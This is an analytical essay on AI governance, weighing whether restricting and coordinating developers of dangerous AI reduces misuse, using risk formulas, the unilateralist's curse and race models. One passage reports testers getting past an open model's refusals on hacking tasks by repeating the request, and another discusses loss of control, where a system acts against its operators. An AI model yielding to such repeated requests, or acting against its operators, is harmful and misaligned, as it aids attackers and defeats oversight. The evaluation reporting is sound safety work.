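# Limiting Who Can Build Dangerous AI: Coordination and the Risk of Totalitarian Control

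## What the question is

Some writers on AI governance argue that the world can prevent catastrophic misuse of advanced AI only if few actors can build dangerous systems and those few cooperate. Nuclear weapons are the obvious model. Only governments have them, and a private group that tried to buy weapons-grade uranium would eventually face armed police.

An authority strong enough to stop everyone from building dangerous AI would itself be dangerous. Suppose thousands of groups can each build an AI system that would help them kill millions of people, for example by guiding them through making a new pathogen. Almost none of them will ever want to, but one may. Suppose also that a single authority can find and stop all of them in time. To do that, it has to know what goes on in every large data centre and be able to shut any of them down by force, and it may end up as the only body with access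 to the strongest AI. If its leaders turn on the people they protect, nobody can stop them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), in which the AI company argues for an American lead over China, warns that AI will soon be powerful enough for governments to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, compares concentrated with widely spread access to AI and finds neither "automatically safe".

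### Compute, weights and the frontier

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers find good values for these numbers by training the model on huge amounts of data. Training takes compute, meaning specialised chips, the software that manages them and the data centres that house them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running one copy of the finished model takes only a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. The expensive step therefore happens once, and it produces a file that anyone who has it can copy for almost nothing.

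Developers can keep that file private and let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. They can then watch for abuse, refuse requests, ban users, fix faults and withdraw the model. Or they can publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight" and lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter it. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them.

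"Frontier" usually refers to the most capable systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines it by capability and sets no fixed threshold of compute, because the boundary keeps moving. But a system that can walk a novice through making a pathogen remains just as dangerous after it falls behind the frontier. A rule that binds only frontier developers will therefore miss a dangerous capability once developers with smaller budgets catch up, and the best open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by only months.

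### Who can build, who can modify and who can only use

A capable actor is a state, company, group or person able to build a dangerous AI system, or to run and modify one that others built. A system is dangerous if it could help cause mass casualties or comparable damage, either because its user intends the harm or because of the system's own behaviour. Arguments about how many capable actors exist are often confused because "having access to AI" can mean training a system, holding a copy of one, or using one through a company's website.

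Very few organisations can train a frontier system. According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, the frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models in the United States. In China the ability is spread across far more companies. Gul counts dozens with competitive models, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. They even include Meituan, a food-delivery company, which released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. The number of companies training frontier systems therefore ranges from three to several dozen, depending on how strictly one counts, and nearly all are in the United States or China. Figures for 2025 cited by Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI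 Safety*, show the same concentration, with 59 significant models from the United States, 35 from China, and one each from France and the United Kingdom.

The chips used to train AI are less concentrated than the skill to train it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates the computing power of five leading American developers at the end of 2025. It ranged from the equivalent of about 600,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard data-centre chip, at SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to 1.7 million at OpenAI. With a million H100s, a laboratory could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Yet the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Many other organisations therefore have chips, even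 if they lack the people or the wish to train a frontier model. Most of the hardware is in one country, however. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

A much larger and less clearly defined group of people can run and modify a model that somebody else trained. Most of the capable open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese; Hedlin names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. The hardware needed to run one varies enormously, and some fit on a personal device. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of eighteen H100s. A hobbyist does not own such a machine, but a university, a mid-sized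 company, a well-funded criminal organisation or almost any government could buy or rent one.

The built-in safeguards aren't much of an obstacle either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested open models on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. A long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

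Everyone else can only use a model through the company that runs it. This is by far the largest group, since OpenAI alone serves around a billion people. Some users get more access than others. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI offer their models with the strongest hacking abilities only to selected organisations. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it a little further on their own data, which blurs the line between using and modifying it. Users of a service can do harm, and Bengio and colleagues found that attempts to trick models past their safeguards still succeed at a high rate. But the company can see what users are doing and cut them off, so they do not count as capable actors, however many there are.

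Anyone who holds a copy of a dangerous model counts as a capable actor, so the number of capable actors can rise suddenly. As long as every dangerous system is closed, the number cannot exceed the few dozen organisations able to train one. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, or a thief posts them online, the number grows to include everyone with the hardware to run it, and no later decision can reduce it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

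### Misuse and the other ways to a catastrophe

Misuse here means harm that a person or state intentionally causes with AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines it more narrowly, as a user acting against the developer's intent. That definition suits a company protecting its own product, but it leaves out harm intended by the developer or by a government behind the developer, which is the main misuse concern in a world with few capable actors.

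Limiting how many actors can build dangerous AI most directly reduces misuse by outsiders, such as terrorist cells, cults, criminal groups, and lone fanatics with technical training. It does nothing to prevent misuse by the actors who can still build it, and it may make them harder to resist.

In an accident, nobody intends harm and the system does not "know" it is causing any. DeepMind gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. The risk of such accidents depends little on the number of capable actors, and more on how many power grids, hospitals and armies hand decisions to AI and how carefully they test it first. A world with a single developer might even do worse, since a hidden fault in its one system would appear everywhere at once.

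Another risk is loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and, in the worst case, they have no clear way to regain control. Each developer that trains a sufficiently powerful system adds a chance of this happening, so fewer developers could mean fewer chances. Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, described a scenario in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any mental work people can) before anyone can build a safe version. Bergal thought existential disaster was much more likely if more than a small number of well-resourced actors can build AGI. Limiting the number of developers doesn't guarantee safety, though, because one careless developer is enough to cause a loss of control.

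A technical solution to loss of control would not also prevent misuse, because an obedient system would obey a murderer too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think that in principle some techniques need not.

Limiting how many actors can build dangerous AI does least to prevent war between AI powers, because a war needs only two. If governments come to believe that AI will decide the balance of power among them, as Anthropic expects it may, excluding every small group would leave the most dangerous conflict, the one between those governments, unresolved. Resolving it would require either a single remaining power or real cooperation between the remaining ones, and trying to reduce two powers to one by force could itself start the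 war.

### Number and cooperation

These differences explain why "fewer actors" and "more coordination" are separate proposals. The number of capable actors and how well they cooperate can vary separately, as four imaginary cases illustrate.

In one possible case, the only developers are two hostile governments, each running one national AI project, and nobody else has the chips to compete. Terrorists cannot get a dangerous system. But each government suspects the other is about to gain a decisive lead, so both skip safety tests and make plans to strike first.

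In the few-and-cooperative case, the same two governments let inspectors into each other's data centres, warn each other about dangerous capabilities and agree to keep model weights secure. Advocates of restriction want this outcome. It shuts outsiders out and lowers the risk of war, but it also lets the two governments dictate terms to everyone else if they choose.

In the scenario where laboratories are many and hostile to each other, five hundred of them in forty countries can build dangerous systems. They share nothing, except that some publish their weights to win customers from the others. Nobody knows which laboratories have which systems, and a laboratory that discovers a new danger keeps it secret.

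If the many laboratories cooperate, the same five hundred report incidents, screen their customers and fix each other's security flaws. This prevents many accidents and much ordinary crime. It does not stop a group that wants mass death, because such a group has no reason to join, or joins and cheats. Even if 499 laboratories keep the agreement, the last one can still build the weapon, and the outcome then depends on how good the defences are.

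The situation in late 2026 is somewhere between the two hostile cases. Three companies lead, dozens are not far behind, and the United States and China compete strongly with each other, as do the companies within each country. Policies can also push the two variables in opposite directions. The US government limits China's supply of advanced chips, which may keep the number of capable actors down but gives China little reason to cooperate.

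### The argument

Set out as premises, the case for restriction runs as follows.

1. Each additional capable actor makes it more likely that somebody will cause a catastrophe with AI.
2. Some capabilities are so destructive that a few misuses, perhaps a single one, would be enough for a catastrophe.
3. Governments and companies can hold the number of capable actors down.
4. No less restrictive policy would reduce the risk enough.
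5. Holding the number down takes monitoring and enforcement across borders.
6. The power that this monitoring and enforcement creates is less dangerous than the misuse it prevents.

The conclusion is that states should keep the number of capable actors small and see to it that the remaining ones cooperate.

Premise 2, if true, would set AI apart from cars. More drivers mean more road deaths, but no country limits driving to a handful of people, because no single driver can kill a million others. Premise 1 depends on what the newcomers are like. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work, raises the objection that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If the number is close to zero, another hundred capable actors would add very little intentional harm, though they could still add accidents and losses of control.

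Someone can accept both of those and still reject the conclusion. If premise 3 is false, restriction has serious downsides and fails anyway. Premise 4 compares restriction with everything else a society might do, such as patching software faster, watching for outbreaks or requiring safeguards on models that stay widely available. It is false if some mixture of these would bring the risk low enough. The approach in the DeepMind paper, for instance, relies on AI itself to harden society's defences, so that even an attacker with a dangerous system could not do severe harm.

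Premise 5 introduces the need for cooperation, because a country that polices its own laboratories perfectly gains little if a laboratory abroad publishes a dangerous model's weights. Bostrom likewise concludes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that general protection would take both far stronger policing within states and reliable cooperation between them. Opponents of restriction often accept premise 5 more readily than supporters of restriction do, since premise 6 becomes harder to believe as the amount of monitoring required grows. Premise 6 is also the hardest to test, because it requires comparing an attack that has not happened with a tyranny that does not exist, and the tyranny might last far longer than the damage from the attack.

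The premises also hold or fail by degrees. Keeping thousands of groups from getting a dangerous system is a different policy from merging the last handful of developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a proposal for a joint project of the United States and its allies that would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, and acknowledges that this would concentrate power further. Cutting the field from thousands of groups to four already shuts out nearly everyone who might want a massacre. A further cut to one excludes only three more developers and removes the last rivals who could check the one that is left, so that step needs a separate defence.

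## Why each additional capable actor adds risk

The case for restriction assumes that each additional capable actor makes a catastrophe more likely, because that actor might cause one on purpose or by mistake. Very few people want a catastrophe, so deliberate attacks become likely only when a great many people have access, but mistakes can become likely with four or five actors.

### The arithmetic

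Suppose N actors are able to cause a catastrophe, and each does so in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. One actor refrains with probability 1 − p, and all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at one in a million, the formula gives these results:

| Actors with access | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Chance after half of them lose access |
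|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 99.3% |
| 1 billion | near certainty | near certainty |

When there are few capable actors, the risk grows almost in proportion to their number, so excluding half of them removes about half the risk. With ten million actors, excluding half would be an enormous undertaking and would barely reduce the risk. Getting the annual risk below 10% would require excluding 99 out of every 100.

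Smaller cuts in the number of actors still give a civilisation some extra time. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the formula over many years to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can destroy it. The median survival time is about 0.7/(N × p) years, so cutting the number of actors to a tenth always makes it ten times longer. If each actor has a one-in-a-million chance per year of destroying the civilisation, it would last about 25 days with ten million such actors and about eight months with one million.

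Sotos searched a database of medical papers to estimate how many people could carry out a biological attack, and found that almost 180,000 people had written five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a civilisation-ending plague, civilisation's median survival time would be 3.8 years, according to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). But an attacker might need staff and equipment as well as knowledge. If only 2,755 entities could carry out the attack, the median would rise to 251 years.

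Nobody has measured p, and these results depend heavily on it. If p were one in a billion, the chance that a million actors would cause a catastrophe in a given year would be 0.1% instead of 63%. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism so far, which might otherwise suggest that p is tiny, mostly to the limits of technology. It argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, which is some evidence for this, but two organisations are too few to show whether p is one in a million or one in a billion.

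The formula also gives every actor the same p, although a state laboratory is far more likely to succeed than an amateur. *Who Should We Fear More* models an attack as a chain of steps. Powerful actors are much rarer than weak ones but more likely to succeed at each step, so if an attack happens, a powerful actor is the most likely culprit. Removing steps can quickly reverse this. Suppose a laboratory succeeds at each step 95% of the time and an amateur 30% of the time. Over ten steps, the laboratory succeeds in about 60% of its attempts and the amateur in about six per million, so a thousand amateurs add almost no risk. If the attack takes only two steps, the amateur succeeds 9% of the time, and a thousand attempts would produce about ninety successes. An AI system that does most of the steps for its user would therefore make the risk depend much more on how many people have access.

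### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Punishment does not deter them, so the danger depends on how many of them get access to a sufficiently destructive technology.

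If willingness to attack is a fixed trait, the risk differs from the yearly chance in the formula. A group of a thousand people either includes a potential attacker or does not, and each year without an attack makes it more likely that the group has none. Choosing its members carefully then helps a lot. Bostrom similarly argues that in the first years of a new technology, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it, closer screening of applicants could noticeably reduce the risk.

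Changing the motives of the whole population would help much less. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be. It might let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone alive, and Bostrom treats each factor of ten as roughly equally likely.

Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation includes the death of 15% of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people. Reaching it would take about 1,200 attackers with the weakest of these weapons and one with the strongest. Suppose that 200 people have both the access and the will. They can devastate civilisation if the weapon requires 200 attackers or fewer. Halving their number to 100 prevents this only if the weapon requires between 101 and 200. That interval covers 0.3 orders of magnitude,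 and the uncertainty about how many attackers are needed covers about three, so halving the number prevents devastation about 10% of the time. If the uncertainty covered six orders of magnitude, the figure would be about 5%.

The same reasoning applies to access. The number of attackers is the number of people with access multiplied by the share of them who are willing, so halving either has the same effect. But access can be cut much further than willingness. No known policy reduces the share of willing people a thousandfold, whereas keeping a model's weights private can mean that dozens of organisations hold them instead of millions of people. In the example, a thousandfold cut in access would reduce the expected number of attackers from 200 to 0.2. There would then usually be no attacker, and halving access again would roughly halve the risk. Bostrom's argument is therefore good against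 modest restrictions on a technology that is already widespread, but poor against keeping a new technology scarce from the start.

This assumes that the people who lose access are just as dangerous as those who keep it. If hobbyists obey a licensing rule and a terrorist cell ignores it, the number of actors falls but the number of attackers stays the same.

### Well-meaning actors who misjudge

Actors who want the best for everyone can also cause a catastrophe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help others develop defences, but it could also help somebody make a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and makes the discovery public by mentioning it at a conference.

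In their model, N agents each consider the same initiative, whose true value to the world is V*. Nobody knows V*. Each agent estimates it with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive, and the initiative goes ahead if even one agent acts. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x, an agent correctly holds back from a harmful initiative with probability F(−V*). All N do so with probability F(−V*)^N, so the chance that somebody goes ahead is

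1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose an initiative has a true value of V* = −1, and agents' errors in estimating it are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An agent will wrongly go ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is 29% with two agents, 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten. This chance rises even though no agent is selfish, reckless or biased towards action. The most optimistic estimate determines whether the initiative goes ahead, and adding agents makes that estimate more likely to be far too high. Auction theorists call a similar effect the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

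This makes mistakes a concern even when there are too few developers for deliberate attacks to add much risk. If each developer has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking, going from one developer to ten adds nine in a million to the chance of an attack. In the example above, the same increase raises the chance of a harmful mistake from 16% to 82%. The effect is strongest for initiatives that are only moderately bad. When V* = −3, the chance of a mistake is about 1% with ten agents, but 74% with a thousand.

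This analysis applies well to the release of model weights. If five developers each hold a model that is somewhat too dangerous to publish, and each honestly weighs the benefits to science and competition against the risk of misuse, the same assumptions give a 58% chance that one of them publishes. One developer's misjudgement could therefore increase the number of capable actors from a handful to millions.

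A few historical cases may show how one actor can cause harm by acting alone. Only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works in the late 1970s, and each kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether this was a mistake. They are surer that Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, made one when he imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859 and started a plague of them. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, was another such case.

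### Remedies that leave the number alone

Reducing the number of agents is one way to lower this risk, but Bostrom and colleagues describe others that don't limit what anyone can do. The simplest is for the agents to share their evidence and arguments before anyone acts, which is often enough. But agents may not know of each other, they may still disagree after hearing all the arguments, and sometimes they would have to share the dangerous information itself.

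An agent can also require stronger evidence before acting. A scientist might reason that her decision to publish matters only if everyone else has decided against it, and in that case she is probably the one who is wrong. In one version of the model, where good and bad initiatives are equally common, the best threshold for acting is an estimated value of 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. If four agents all use a threshold of 1, the chance that they launch the V* = −1 initiative falls from 50% to 9%. They also miss some good opportunities, since an initiative with V* = 1 goes ahead 94% of the time instead of almost always.

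So the curse affects naive agents much more than rational ones, but even perfect rationality does not remove it completely. If everyone treats the others' silence as bad news and stays silent whatever their own evidence, the silence no longer provides any information. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which each agent sees a green light that is right 75% of the time. With several agents, the best strategy is to act on a green light only some of the time, and less often as the number of agents grows. Few people make decisions this way, and they may not know how many other agents there are.

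The remaining remedy is for agents to defer to a group rule, or to "comply in action, defy in thought". If five agents hold a majority vote on the V* = −1 initiative and respect the result, the chance of a mistake falls from 58% to 3%. Even an arbitrary rule helps. If the tallest agent decides, the chance is 16%, however many agents there are. American microbiologists followed something like a group rule in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

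A vote among the actors capable of building a dangerous AI could be biased toward building it. Governments and companies that consider the technology too dangerous might never develop it and so have no vote, which would leave the decision to those who were most optimistic to begin with. National laws help only within a country. If every laboratory obeys its own government, the unilateralist's curse reappears among governments, and the most permissive one decides for the world.

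All these remedies depend on good intentions. A member of the apocalyptic residual will not respect a majority vote, so Bostrom's remedy for that group is surveillance. Competition weakens good intentions, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that racing can push the developers most worried about catastrophe to go fastest.

### Shared errors and motives

Both formulas assume independence, which is rarely realistic. AI developers read the same papers, hire each other's staff and run similar tests, so they are likely to make some of the same errors. If ten agents shared exactly the same error, they would behave like a single agent and launch the V* = −1 initiative 16% of the time instead of 82%. If half of the variance in their errors were shared, the figure would be about 54%. The number of actors would still matter, but much less than the basic model suggests.

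Shared errors also make it less useful to consult others. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, a forum post that defends people who act alone, gives the example of a majority who all take their opinion from the same guru. Their shared opinion would look like broad agreement in a vote, even though it came from one person. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", forming their opinions separately and then combining them before acting.

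Malicious motives can also be correlated. A war or a new ideology can make many people willing to attack at once, and Bostrom expects a first attack to give other people the idea. Suppose a million actors are each twice as dangerous as before in half of all years and harmless in the other half. The chance of at least one attack in a year falls from 63% to 43%, but attacks are more likely to happen together. Simultaneous attacks could overwhelm defences that can handle one at a time.

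### Institutions and dissenters

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks society already handles the problem in many areas. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch such dangers. Most new businesses fail, yet everyone benefits when founders ignore the majority and try anyway. International negotiations force governments to share information before they act.

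According to Armstrong, the curse matters most for rare but extreme risks, in poorly regulated areas and for new technologies. Institutions have learned little about any of these from past disasters. For instance, when critics challenged experiments that made flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers relied on reviews designed for ordinary science. Armstrong wrote that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would fall into all three categories. The release of model weights supports that view, since it has no equivalent of the later drug trials. Testing has to happen before release, and the developer that wants to publish usually decides whether the results are good enough.

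Another objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* lists Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought nobody should leak them.

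They concede that following the group might not have made history better overall. One of their answers is that successful rebels are easier to remember than failed ones. Another is that people in the past were far too obedient, so the curse may have helped by counteracting this. The Ellsberg case also depends on who votes, since the American public might have wanted to see the papers even if officials did not. In 2013 Bostrom and colleagues added that better coordination can make an already powerful group more dangerous, as with a cartel of mafia bosses that would collapse if any one left. The same could be true of a small group of governments that control all advanced AI.

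These examples do not show that one person should be free to take an irreversible risk on everyone's behalf. Semmelweis's advice was easy to reverse, but the publication of a pathogen or a set of weights is not. Petrov prevented a disaster by refusing to go along with it, which supports the view that a launch is safer when it requires several people's consent than when any one of them can order it.

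### One actor can also block a good plan

Requiring everyone's consent also carries a risk, because the same model applies in reverse. If each of five governments has to ratify a good treaty, with V* = 1, the chance that at least one mistakenly refuses is 58%, rising to 82% with ten governments. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and some vetoes may reflect an honest misjudgement of the common good. *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse* applies the point to censorship, where the most pessimistic reviewer decides if any single reviewer can block a publication.

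*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) illustrates how much an organisation's decision rule can affect the risks it takes. In its example, an organisation is offered a bet that wins or loses 10. If approval must be unanimous, the organisation accepts only when the chance of winning is at least 73%. If any one member can accept for everyone, 11% is enough.

For dangerous AI, this suggests requiring many parties to consent before anyone takes an irreversible step, such as releasing weights, and few before anyone pauses. It also means that an agreement would be easier to reach with fewer capable states, even if all of them are honest. A majority vote would normally override a single mistaken refusal, and countries often go ahead without a holdout. They can't easily do so with a treaty to restrict AI if the holdout can build dangerous systems, because it can keep building them after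 everyone else has stopped.

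## Racing developers, and whether to merge them

The unilateralist's curse describes agents who each decide alone, but AI developers also watch each other. One that fears losing to a rival may skip precautions it would otherwise have taken. An extra developer can therefore make the existing ones more dangerous, besides adding a danger of its own. Merging developers would relieve the pressure to race, but it would also leave fewer of them to keep each other in check.

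### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race to build the first powerful AI as a game between n teams. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

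A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage if µ is 1 and a small one if µ is 10.

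Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is ε × se/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε × 1/n. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its choice, the gain equals the cost:

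se/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is 1 − s, which gives

risk = 1 − µ/(en) if µ is less than en, and 0 otherwise

With µ = 1 and e = 1, five teams produce an 80% risk and two teams a 50% risk, but five teams with e = 0.4 also produce a 50% risk. The risk here depends only on e multiplied by the number of teams, so better relations between teams can lower it just as mergers can. More teams raise the risk because the gain from cutting corners, ε/µ, stays the same however many rivals there are, while the expected loss shrinks as each team becomes less likely to be the one whose AI gets built.

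### When more teams lower the risk

The result can reverse when each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so only teams with capability below en − e + 1 compromise on safety. With e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% at µ = 1, but lowers it from 3.0% to 1.3% at µ = 5.

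At µ = 5, a disaster can happen only if even the most capable team is fairly weak. With two teams, a team takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5, and both are that weak 9% of the time. Five teams compete harder, so any team below 3 takes risks, but all five are below 3 only 8% of the time. The best of five weak teams is also usually closer to the threshold than the best of two, so it takes smaller risks, and its average chance of causing a disaster is one in six instead of one in three. At µ = 1, every team is below the threshold whether there are two or five, and the harder competition makes five teams more dangerous than two.

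If all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. Extra teams make a close contest more likely, so they always increase the risk. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk can also rise when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, µ = 5 and e = 1, the risk is zero if no team knows any capabilities, 5% if each team knows only its own and 19% if every team knows them all. Armstrong and colleagues advised building trust, sharing discoveries, encouraging groups to merge and, in some situations, keeping capabilities secret.

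The model makes merging look better than it is. In it, any team can be completely safe by going more slowly, so a lone team would never cause a disaster, but real developers do not know how to make a very powerful AI completely safe at any speed. The game also ends when the first AI works, and that counts as a success whatever the winner then does with it, so misuse by the winner or a dictatorship built on its AI cannot count against a merger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes a further assumption, that a disaster hurts all firms equally. The teams also choose their safety levels once and cannot react to each other afterwards.

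### Luck, and time to respond

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete, and the one with the higher score is only more likely to win. How much more likely depends on a parameter m, which they call decisiveness. If m is zero, the two states have equal chances, and as m grows, the model approaches the 2013 one. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state can greatly improve its odds by giving up a little safety.

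Luck also weakens the case for secrecy. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is above about 6, the value at which a state whose score is half a point higher wins 95% of the time. In less decisive races, the states that relax after discovering a wide gap matter more than those that panic after discovering a narrow one. They cite the missile race of the 1950s as an example of secrecy intensifying a race. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of a huge arsenal, and the United States, unable to see how small it was, built missiles as fast as it could. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

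They also find that the race gets worse if the losers' precautions matter too, as they do when several laboratories each run risky tests. Each participant then has a reason to rely on the others' caution and be less careful itself.

Allowing developers to respond to each other can change the outcome more fundamentally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing at full speed forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can sustain a pattern of advancing until safety research falls behind and then waiting for it to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.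 *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the catastrophe would be. Each player expects to suffer the catastrophe whichever side deploys first, so its size doesn't affect the player's choice. The disagreement is about whether one side's pause can lead the other to pause. A developer has a strong reason to wait if it expects its rival to stop too, but almost none if it expects the rival to carry on.

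This also reverses the 2013 lesson about information. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their internal models can do, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival notices. So if developers can react to each other, openness about capabilities helps sustain restraint.

### How much the number of developers matters

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race using illustrative numbers. The model covers a "takeoff" period that starts when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Laboratories decide how much of their computing power to use to make models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but a laboratory that finishes late is less likely to win the commercial prize.

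With N laboratories, each accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the accumulated danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly rate at which the laboratory discounts future profits, κ measures how much a month's lead improves its odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes only to the winner. N multiplies r because each laboratory counts only its own fraction of the harm it might do to all of them. The other term reflects the chance to take the winner's share from N − 1 rivals. With three laboratories, the threshold is 8.3% a month. A rule binding all three equally would lower it to r, or 0.25%, because no laboratory could gain on the others.

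| Laboratories | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

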